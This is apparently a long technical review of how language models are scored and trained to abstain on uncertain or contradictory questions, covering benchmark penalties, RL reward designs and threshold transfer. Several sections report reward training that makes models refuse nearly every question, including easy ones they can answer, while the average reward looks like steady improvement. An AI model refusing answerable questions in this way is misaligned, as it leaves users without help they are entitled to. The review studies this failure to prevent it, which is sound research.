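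*CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It calls the average score "truthfulness". To maximize it, a reader should answer only when its confidence is above 50% if it expects a correct answer to be perfect, or above 67% if it expects one to be merely acceptable. "Missing" answers include "I don't know", requests for clarification and empty responses caused by system errors, so the score doesn't distinguish those errors from abstentions. *Honest AI* (2024) describes fine-tuning small models to say "I don't know" for a test that uses the same four values.

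The most current results come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason to penalise wrong guesses more than abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so c = 1 and r = 0. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy.

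Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + abstained)

A model that always abstains would have a rate of zero. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, about 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with 1%. The two small models probably rank so well because they decline most questions.

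Claude Fable 5.2 shows the opposite pattern. It answers 79% of questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly, leaving about 9% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the questions it doesn't get right, must therefore be over 50%. It still has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly.

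Which model is best depends on c. With these counts, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 at c = 3 and −29 at c = 9. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places it among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so it would score at least 24 at c = 9. This comparison assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the test stated the higher penalty. Both models' figures measure recall from memory, not how they handle contradictory documents.

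### Guarding a test against constant abstention

When a score assigns values to errors and abstentions and sets r = 0, a reader that always abstains gets a known score. Beating that score doesn't show whether a reader understands contradictions, but test designers can check this in several ways.

The most useful scoring method is to pair each contradictory set of documents with a version in which the documents agree. A reader passes the pair only if it responds correctly to both. A reader that always abstains or always answers scores zero, and one that abstains at random can expect to pass at most 25% of pairs. GPT-4, which recognised only 44% of the consistent passages in WikiContradict, could have passed no more than 44% of such pairs. The edits used to make the pairs have to be hard to spot, or a reader could learn to recognise them instead of the contradiction.

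Requiring a minimum coverage is simpler but can force errors. On the 100-question test, requiring readers to answer at least 70 questions would guarantee ten or more missed abstentions, since the documents settle only 60. Applying the minimum only to those 60 questions avoids this. The careful reader answers 54 of them, or 90%. The 45% cut-off that Voss mentions is a minimum for accuracy, not coverage. It excludes tiny models that rarely answer, but it would also exclude a weak model that judged its own limits perfectly.

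Designers can also ask the reader to answer every question it declined, to see how many correct answers it withheld. Suppose the reader that always answers is the careful reader with abstention forbidden. The 36 withheld answers then include 4 right and 32 wrong ones, so most of the abstentions were worthwhile. Moon found much less selective abstention in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. With the "I abstain" line and t = 0.5, the model withheld its answer to 483 of 500 questions, but when told never to abstain, it got 32% of those 483 right.

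Abstaining on all 483 questions was still better than answering them all, because two-thirds of the answers were wrong, but the model failed to pick out the better answers. Across the twelve model versions, Moon applied an external threshold to each model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct, adjusted to match actual results. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, while the models answered only 7% when they made the decision themselves. On the penalty scale, the threshold scored about 18 points per 100 questions and the models' own decisions scored about 5.

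This advantage depended on having labelled answers from the same kind of question. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one question set and used them on another with more obscure facts, the external threshold at t = 0.75 scored lower than abstaining on every question.

Setiawan counts needless abstentions only where the reader can answer correctly, but the target should still be above zero. At c = 3, a perfectly calibrated reader withholds every answer in which it has 60% confidence, and 60% of those answers are right. The count is most informative when comparing two readers with the same coverage.

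Reporting trivial readers as baselines takes almost no extra work. It matters most on the scale that gives t points for abstaining, where a score can look respectable and still be lower than that of constant abstention. In one of Moon's comparisons, a system scored 0.65 out of a possible 1 at t = 0.75, where constant abstention scores 0.75. All twelve model versions also fell below constant abstention at that threshold under the original rule, by 0.23 to 1.08 points per question on the penalty scale.

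A test should use several values of c and state each one to the reader. With only t = 0.75, the 91% abstention rate in Moon's study could have looked like obedience to a strict rule. Testing at 0.5 and 0.9 exposed the mistake. Using several values also lets testers check individual questions, since a reader with stable beliefs should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Under the original rule, the twelve versions did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst did it on 40.1%.

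### Who should set the price

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but that harm differs between questions, applications and groups of users. They prefer to state a confidence threshold openly, even an arbitrary or random one, so that developers need not agree on the correct value. Stating a threshold works well for measuring whether a model can adjust its caution, but it does not establish how cautious a product should be. People also rarely attach a threshold to their questions.

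A default of c = 1 is still a choice, since it sets a 50% confidence threshold for every question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false claim about how many people an elevator can carry. A 50% threshold may be acceptable for the first but would be reckless for the second. Test designers can avoid choosing c for everyone by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that anyone can compute the score at their own c. Results at several stated penalties are still better, because one set of counts describes the reader only at the level of caution it showed in that test.

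The people who deploy a system can usually set c best, because they can estimate how much harm errors do. Suppose a right date for the treaty saves a clerk ten minutes, a wrong one takes an hour to correct, and an abstention changes nothing. Then c = 6 and r = 0, and the system should give a single date only when it is more than 86% confident. For a student, a right date might save the same ten minutes but a wrong one waste only five, so c = 0.5 and the threshold is 33%. If two dates are equally plausible, the system's confidence in either is at most 50%, so it should abstain for the clerk but guess for the student.

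A two-sided answer, which gives both dates and their sources, is worth 0.4 points if it saves either person four minutes. Using this value for r raises the break-even confidence to 91% for the clerk and 60% for the student. At 50% confidence, both are now better off hearing that the sources disagree.

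## How training rewards can teach a reader to abstain too often

Developers can use the same kind of score to train a reader. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a program or judge model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A reader that maximised this reward would abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 50%. In practice, some small models trained this way have learned to abstain on every question, including ones they can answer.

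Wei and colleagues compared the ternary reward with a binary one, which gives −1 for anything except a right answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with it, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions 0.5 or −0.5 points and concluded that zero was best, but the score they used to compare the results also gives abstentions zero. If an abstention is worth half a point to users, the model trained with 0.5 does slightly better than the one trained with zero, at 51.6 against 49.2.

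### Eight responses to the same question

*TruthRL* and most of the later studies use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers each training question several times, and the algorithm compares the responses with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here are the advantages under the ternary reward for some groups of eight:

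| Right / wrong / abstained | Average reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 2 / 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| 1 / 5 / 2 | −0.50 | 2.12 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 / 6 / 2 | −0.75 | none | −0.58 | 1.73 |
| 0 / 1 / 7 | −0.125 | none | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 0 / 0 / 8 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Early in training, a weak model produces many such groups, so it learns to abstain more. A right answer still gets the highest advantage, but only if the model produces one. When all eight responses in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. If each response has only a 1% chance of being an answer, about 92% of groups contain only abstentions.

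The binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward, so a group with only those two doesn't teach the model to abstain. But in every other group, right answers get a higher reward than abstentions, and the model stops abstaining.

### Evidence that training collapses

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in Llama-3.1-8B trained on Natural Questions without documents. Among the groups that affect how often a model abstains, the most common were those with only wrong answers and abstentions. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained 100% of the time. With 128 or 256, its accuracy still dropped early in training.

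Small changes in the reward can make a large difference. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions and varied the reward for abstaining. The table adds the break-even confidence for each reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
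| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the break-even confidence passed 46.8%. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every break-even value in the table, and never collapsed into frequent abstention. The test had only about 100 questions, but these differences are too large to be noise.

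Training can also leave a model abstaining too rarely. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training. With an abstention reward of −0.25, it never learned to abstain because it produced almost no abstentions for the algorithm to reward.

### Conditions for collapse

In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, derived conditions under which training drifts towards constant abstention. In the class of models they analysed, collapse requires all three of these:

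- Answering every training question would lose points on average.
- The decision to answer depends on values that all questions share, so pressure to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones.
- The model chooses during training whether to answer or abstain.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the other half, for an average of 55%. With an error penalty of c = 1, answering everything earns 0.1 points per question, so the first condition fails. With c = 4.5, answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. The best policy would still answer the easy half, but in simulations with these values, the trained model answered nothing.

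Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model (a KL penalty), but this may not stop the model from learning to abstain too often. If p is the model's probability of answering, the push from the reward and the pull back towards the original model both contain the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%, so both weaken as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

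GRPO adds another problem when answers become rare. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty c is 1 point or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the difference. Training then behaves as if c were 1. A developer who sets c = 9 to enforce a 90% threshold would push the model to answer questions it has only a 60% chance of getting right.

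Che and colleagues also tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 easy questions, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

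In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but its average probability of answering reached only 65%. The researchers chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points, so the experiments show how collapse happens but don't measure how common it is.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues point out that *TruthRL* used c = 1, and that retrieved documents may have made the average reward for answering higher than the reward for abstaining. The published results fit this explanation. The table compares models before and after training with the ternary reward.

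| Study and test | Model | Right / wrong before | Right / wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG with documents | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 / 38.4 | 50.4 / 17.3 | 32.3% |
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG with documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8 / 43.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 | 24.0% |
| Wei and colleagues, CRAG without documents | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.1 / 44.5 | 38.7 / 16.3 | 45.0% |
| Gao and colleagues, Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 53.6% |
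| Wei and colleagues, CRAG without documents | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 / 48.1 | 24.9 / 8.7 | 66.4% |
| Gao and colleagues, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose in the two cases where right answers outnumbered wrong ones at the start and fell in the other four. None of the six ended in total abstention, so starting with more wrong answers than right ones does not guarantee that outcome. These results come from test questions, while the theory is about the training questions. Still, comparing the number of right and wrong answers before training is an easy way to spot the risk.

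A high abstention rate is not necessarily excessive. The last model in the table abstained on 83% of the questions, but its score at c = 1 rose from −21.5 to 6.8. Whether users are better off depends on how much they value the right answers it stopped giving.

### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group of responses. If at least one response is right, abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. To avoid early collapse, training starts with a binary reward on half the questions and later applies the group-based reward to all of them. Using only the binary reward in the first stage failed because the model stopped abstaining and never resumed.

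At c = 1, KARL scored higher than the ternary reward in seven of eight comparisons, covering two models and four question sets. The exception was Qwen on Natural Questions, where KARL scored 2.1 and the ternary reward scored 6.8. KARL gave more right answers there (26.3% against 11.9%), but also nearly five times as many wrong ones.

KARL's rule would be a poor fit for contradictory documents because it treats a question as answerable after one lucky guess. If a reader guesses at random between 1918 and 1919 as the year of the treaty, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of eight guesses will match the reference answer. Training would then punish abstention on a question that the documents can't settle.

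*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ = right / (right + wrong) is the share of attempts that are right. In the group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 0.67 and the abstentions' advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63. *TIAR* adds this term after calculating the ordinary advantages, because changing the reward itself also weakened the signal from right answers to hard questions.

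This discourages abstention on easy questions but doesn't prevent collapse. When every attempt is wrong, p̂ is zero and abstentions gain a full extra point, which strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. The measured benefit was also small. With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 AbstentionBench question sets, about what chance would give. Each figure comes from a single training run.

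### Limiting abstention across a batch

A model that has to search can collapse into near-constant abstention especially easily, since abstaining takes far less work than several rounds of searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they gave 0.05 points for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of test questions. With that reward, a reader should answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right, so the threshold alone can't explain the result. When the researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching before this training, it abstained only 44.1% of the time, even with a reward of 0.8 for abstaining.

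Their method, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for each question. It first estimates p, the chance that a version of the model trained without abstention gets the question right, and then sets

base reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, abstaining pays better than answering when p is below 50%. With γ = 0.2, the switch happens at about 25%, so the model tries harder questions.

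AWA-RL also compares the share of abstentions in each training batch, m, with an expected share, μ, which is the average base reward. If m is too high, it lowers the reward:

reward = base − (m − μ)/(1 − μ) × (base + 1)

Suppose a question has a base reward of 0.17, the expected share is 20% and the model abstains 60% of the time. The reward for abstaining falls to about −0.42, which is worse than the zero for a wrong answer. This penalty can stop a drift towards abstention but can't reverse a complete collapse, because if all responses to a question are abstentions, they receive the same lowered reward and their advantages are still zero.

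After the initial training in searching, the model trained with AWA-RL (γ = 0.2) got 52.9% of questions right and 27.9% wrong, and abstained on the rest. With a fixed abstention reward of zero, it got 55.2% right and 43.6% wrong. Without the initial training, the model still got 45.9% right with AWA-RL, but none right with a fixed abstention reward of 0.05.

### Credit for saying what is missing

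*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a bare refusal less than one with a correct explanation. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3 points, and correctly explaining why the question can't be answered earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. Excluding a separate point for correct formatting, a reader that always abstained without a correct explanation would therefore average −0.61, while one that always answered wrongly would average 0.

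The penalty for needless abstention mattered most. These are results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Penalty for needless abstention | Accuracy, answerable | Needless abstentions | Correct abstentions | Abstained with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

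Removing the credit for explanations lowered the rate of correct explanations from 55.1% to 50.2%, but it also reduced needless abstentions from 20.4% to 17.2%. Much of the model's ability to explain came from earlier training on written examples. Without them, it gave a correct explanation for only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions.

This approach requires someone to label which questions are answerable and what is missing from the others. When a reader abstains because documents contradict each other, it should have to identify the conflicting claims and explain why the evidence doesn't settle them. If "the documents disagree" were enough, the reader could earn the full reward without checking whether the disagreement can be resolved.

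### Rewarding confidence instead of abstention

Another solution is to make the model answer every training question and state its confidence, then withhold low-confidence answers only in use. Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* gives as

reward = y − (s − y)²

where s is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, so confident errors cost the most. Since the model can't abstain during training, it can't collapse into constant abstention.

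The separate credit for a right answer is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues show that the credit should be worth more than 1 point to rule this out completely, and they used 2. Their version raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, on the same mix of questions that made the ternary reward collapse. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence stated in words.

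*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* instead rewards the order of the confidence scores. It ranks all the responses in a training batch by confidence and rewards each one by its weight in AURC, positive if the response is right and negative if it is wrong. In a batch of eight, the most confident response would gain or lose 2.72 points and the least confident 0.125. The actual batches had 1,536 responses.

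After training on HotpotQA questions with incomplete or distracting passages, Qwen2.5-7B gave these results on similar questions:

| Reward | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| AURC weights | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The Brier reward made confidence match accuracy much better, but the AURC reward was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On questions that all three models (one per reward) got right, or all three got wrong, the Brier-trained model averaged 45% confidence when right and 39% when wrong. The AURC-trained model averaged 89% and 52%.

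Good ranking doesn't guarantee useful coverage. On medical exam questions with a target accuracy of 75%, the AURC-trained model met the target but answered only 3% of the questions (about 38 of 1,273). Few people would use a system that declines 97% of their questions, though that much caution may be right for this model.

### Abstaining whenever documents disagree

A reader could learn to abstain whenever documents contradict each other while behaving normally on other questions. Suppose 40 of 100 training questions have contradictory documents. The documents settle 25 of them, and on the other 15 the test counts any single answer as wrong. Early in training, the reader gets 10 of the 25 right. Under the ternary reward, answering all 40 earns 10 − 30 = −20 points, while abstaining on all 40 earns zero. Resolving the 25 and abstaining on the 15 would earn 25 points, but that requires working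 out which source is right, which is harder than noticing a disagreement. Once the reader abstains on all 40, it no longer produces the right answers that could teach it to resolve contradictions.

This is a prediction based on how the rewards work, and the experiments above provide little direct evidence for or against it. Gao, Jha, Che and their colleagues used questions without retrieved documents, and Pan and colleagues leave retrieval to future work. Some of the questions in *Abstain-R1* contradict themselves, but that is different from a conflict between sources. Wei, Zhang and their colleagues used retrieved documents, but they don't separate contradictory documents from consistent ones in their main results.

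The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. The gains from training on CATS mostly reflect better detection of missing evidence. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* argues that rewarding refusals directly can teach a model to refuse in familiar settings without judging whether its reasoning is sound. The paper instead trains models to compare pairs of solutions to maths problems, which raised abstention F1 by 5.6 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. But the paper's version of CONFLICTS accepts "I don't know" on half the questions, so a reader that abstained at any sign of disagreement would score well on it.

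Varying the documents for a single question can expose the shortcut. The table does this for the year of the treaty.

| Documents | Correct response | Reader that abstains on any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The archive and the book both give 1918 | 1918 | 1918 |
| The archive gives 1918, the book 1919 | Abstain or report both, depending on the test's rule | Abstains |
| The same, plus a publisher's notice correcting the book to 1918 | 1918 | Abstains |
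| Both give 1918 but disagree about the number of delegates | 1918 | Abstains |
| One gives 1918, the other November 1918 | 1918 | May abstain |
| Neither gives a year, and nothing conflicts | Abstain | May guess |

Pairing each contradictory set with a consistent one, as in the first two rows, catches a reader that always abstains. But where the rule calls for abstention, a reader with the shortcut passes both rows. The publisher's notice is the most important control because the documents still contradict each other, but the reader can resolve the contradiction. The unresolved version should include an irrelevant notice of similar length, or the reader could learn to answer whenever it sees a third document.

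Developers can use the same controls during training by tracking right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for each row. If abstention rises equally with and without the correction, the reader is responding to the disagreement and ignoring the evidence that resolves it, even if the average reward is rising.

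## Whether scores carry over to other contradictions and to planted documents

A reader that abstains well on one set of contradictions may do badly on another, so before deploying it, developers need to know whether its scores will hold for documents unlike those in the test. The models that Muhamed and colleagues tested identified 83% of contradictions within one passage but only 42% among ten passages, and Setiawan's small models noticed missing answers far better than false ones.

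On new data, confidence scores may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. Even if they still do, a threshold chosen on old data may let through too many errors or withhold too many right answers. Suppose a reader gives 95% confidence to a third of its answers, 80% to another third and 60% to the rest, and its designers will accept a selective risk of up to 15%. The table shows the share of right answers at each confidence level.

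| Confidence | Familiar contradictions | New type A | New type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 65% |

On familiar contradictions, a threshold of 80% gives a risk of 12.5%, so the designers choose it. On type A, the same threshold gives a risk of 27.5%. Raising it to 95% would cut the risk to 10% but halve coverage. On type B, the risk is 35% at every threshold, because confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. The designers can use labelled examples to correct the threshold for type A, but they need a better measure of confidence for type B.

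### An early test with unfamiliar questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained BERT, a small early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia. When the model gave an answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets. Ranking answers by this probability therefore put too many from the other datasets near the top.

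The researchers also trained a separate program, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. It used the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. These are averages over 20 combinations of datasets:

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
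| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The extra training dataset was always different from the unfamiliar dataset in the test, so training on one kind of new question helped with another. It helped most when the two datasets were similar, for example when both used web snippets. No other dataset helped much with the multi-fact questions in HotpotQA. Training on contradictions caused by outdated pages may likewise help little with contradictions between medical studies.

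Much of the calibrator's gain seems to have come from detecting unfamiliar datasets. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, the calibrator did almost no better than the model's own probability. Removing passage length, which differs greatly between datasets, from its inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%.

These coverage figures measure only the ranking, because Kamath and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test using that test's correct answers, which are not available in actual use.

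### Thresholds chosen on old data

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested fixed thresholds on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using school science questions without documents. For each model, they chose the most permissive threshold that kept the risk at or below 10% with 95% confidence.

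Changing the prompt was enough to make the threshold unreliable for Qwen3-4B. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the risk from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A formally worded prompt barely changed the risk, so it is hard to predict which changes matter.

Qwen's measured risk also exceeded 10% more often when the new data contained a larger share of hard questions. The researchers repeated the test 500 times with different samples. The risk exceeded 10% in 11% of the trials when the old and new data contained similar questions, and in 47% when hard questions made up half of the new data instead of a third. Part of that increase arose because the researchers had used Qwen's own confidence to define "hard", but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's confidence.

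A threshold can also be too strict. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of the science questions when the threshold was chosen on those questions, but 28.8% when it was chosen on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam. The other two models answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold.

Choosing a new threshold takes more than a few labelled questions. Establishing a 10% limit on the error rate at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers, all of them correct. The threshold let Llama answer 27.7% of the science questions after the researchers labelled 50 of them, and 70.4% after they labelled 500.

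Other results are mixed:

- *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports risks of 24.5% and 12.1% for two models on changed data, with a target of 10%. But the method behind these figures controls how often a set of candidate answers includes the right one, so the change in data may not explain all of the excess.
- In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one test of long factual answers kept the risk broadly near its target on another.
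- In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds missed their target abstention rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. That test moved them between random halves of one dataset, so it says little about new kinds of questions.

### A comparison from image questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, ran a stricter test with questions about images. They trained a small model to score answers partly by whether the answering model had looked at the relevant part of the image. Then they chose a threshold on 3,695 answers from one model, Pixel-Reasoner, and applied it unchanged to another model, o3, on five new datasets. They chose the threshold for an error penalty of c = 2, which corresponds to a break-even confidence of 67%. Their published scores give or imply these results:

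| Dataset | Errors when o3 answers everything | Coverage at the fixed threshold | Selective risk at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details in photos) | 14% | 18% | 4% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (traffic, maps, diagrams) | 41% | 11% | 13% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 53% | 21% | 23% |

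The ranking carried over well enough to cut the error rate on every dataset, but the same threshold produced error rates from 4% to 23%. The rate was at most 10% on two of the five datasets. About a third of the VizWiz questions have no answer, and the test counts any response to them as wrong. The questions without answers resemble contradictions that the documents can't settle.

Whether the fixed threshold was good enough depended on the penalty, c. At c = 2, the system scored above constant abstention on all five datasets. At c = 100, with a threshold chosen for that penalty, its average score was below zero. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore say their results don't establish risk control on new data.

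### Detectors that need to know the kind of evidence

The health-question study by Han and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an error detector works across different kinds of conflicting evidence. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting errors, both for the detector behind their conflict-aware score and for the version trained on a substitute label.

| Pages supplied | Model's confidence | Trained on errors in that condition | Trained on falls in confidence |
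|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page only | 0.478 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| Both pages, incorrect first | 0.655 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

Han and colleagues trained the last detector, which they call "cross-condition", on falls in confidence rather than on errors from a different condition. They labelled an answer as risky if the model's confidence was more than 30 points lower than when it had only the correct page. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so every answer with this label has a confidence below 70%. They trained the other detector to find wrong answers with confidence above 70%, so no answer could count as risky under both labels. The low scores are good evidence that a fall in confidence is a poor guide to confident errors, but they don't measure how much worse a detector performs when it moves from one kind of evidence to another.

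That loss could be large, because a deployed reader's input doesn't come labeled with the kind of evidence it contains. Disagreement between two pages is often detectable, but a single false page may look just like a correct one. An answer that agrees with the page is a sign of error if every training example contains only a false page, but a sign of success if every example contains only a correct one. A detector trained on false pages could therefore withhold good answers when the page is correct. The 0.718 applies when the page is already known to be false, and in that case it would be better to discard the page.

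Scores carried over much better to new questions of the same kind. When the researchers set thresholds for their combined score on training questions and applied them to other questions in the same condition, average coverage was within three points of each target. A fair test of transfer would train one detector on several conditions and test it on a condition left out of training.

### When the search system changes

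A reader's abstention rate also depends on where its documents come from. Xie and colleagues found that adding search reduced correct abstentions, and they also compared document sources for six of their models. Switching from an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia to web search lowered the average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 46.5%. The rate fell for five of the models and stayed level for one, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly.

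The documents' content made a larger difference. When all the relevant documents seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, the models correctly abstained only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them suggested that the question had no answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or contradicting a claim, the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. These groups contain different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Adding ten artificial documents per question that suggested it had no answer raised correct abstentions by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search seldom retrieved them.

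A remedy may also work for one model and fail for another. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that reports when a search has failed and why. With two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5, the tool more than tripled abstentions on unanswerable questions and cut wrong answers by 84%, without reducing accuracy on answerable ones. It did little for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which answered from memory instead. For them, the paper recommends putting the instruction to abstain in the system prompt.

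### A held-out test

A random split of a dataset puts the same kinds of contradiction in both parts, so it can't show whether a score carries over to new kinds. Designers should keep whole groups out of the data used for training and choosing the threshold.

| Group kept back | Example | Weakness it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of conflict | Choose the threshold on outdated pages, test on disputed research | The reader relies on words such as "former" |
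| Document source | Choose it on Wikipedia, test on web pages | Confidence depends on style or format |
| Topic | Choose it on history, test on medicine | The reader depends on what it remembers |
| Document order | Choose it with the correct page first, test with it last | The reader favours the first page |

Changing one of these at a time shows which change lowers the score, and changing all of them shows how well the reader might perform in a new use. All versions of a question should stay in the same part of the split. Otherwise a detector could learn the answer to the treaty question from one pair of documents in training and reuse it on another pair in testing. Document order needs more than a split by question. Designers should use different questions for each order in the split, then show every test question in both orders to measure how many answers change.

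The designers then fix the threshold and run the reader on both familiar and new groups. Suppose they accept a risk of 15% and get these results from 200 questions in each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Test | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conflicts, fixed threshold | 60% (53–67%) | 10% (6–17%) |
| New kind of conflict, fixed threshold | 55% (48–62%) | 30% (22–39%) |
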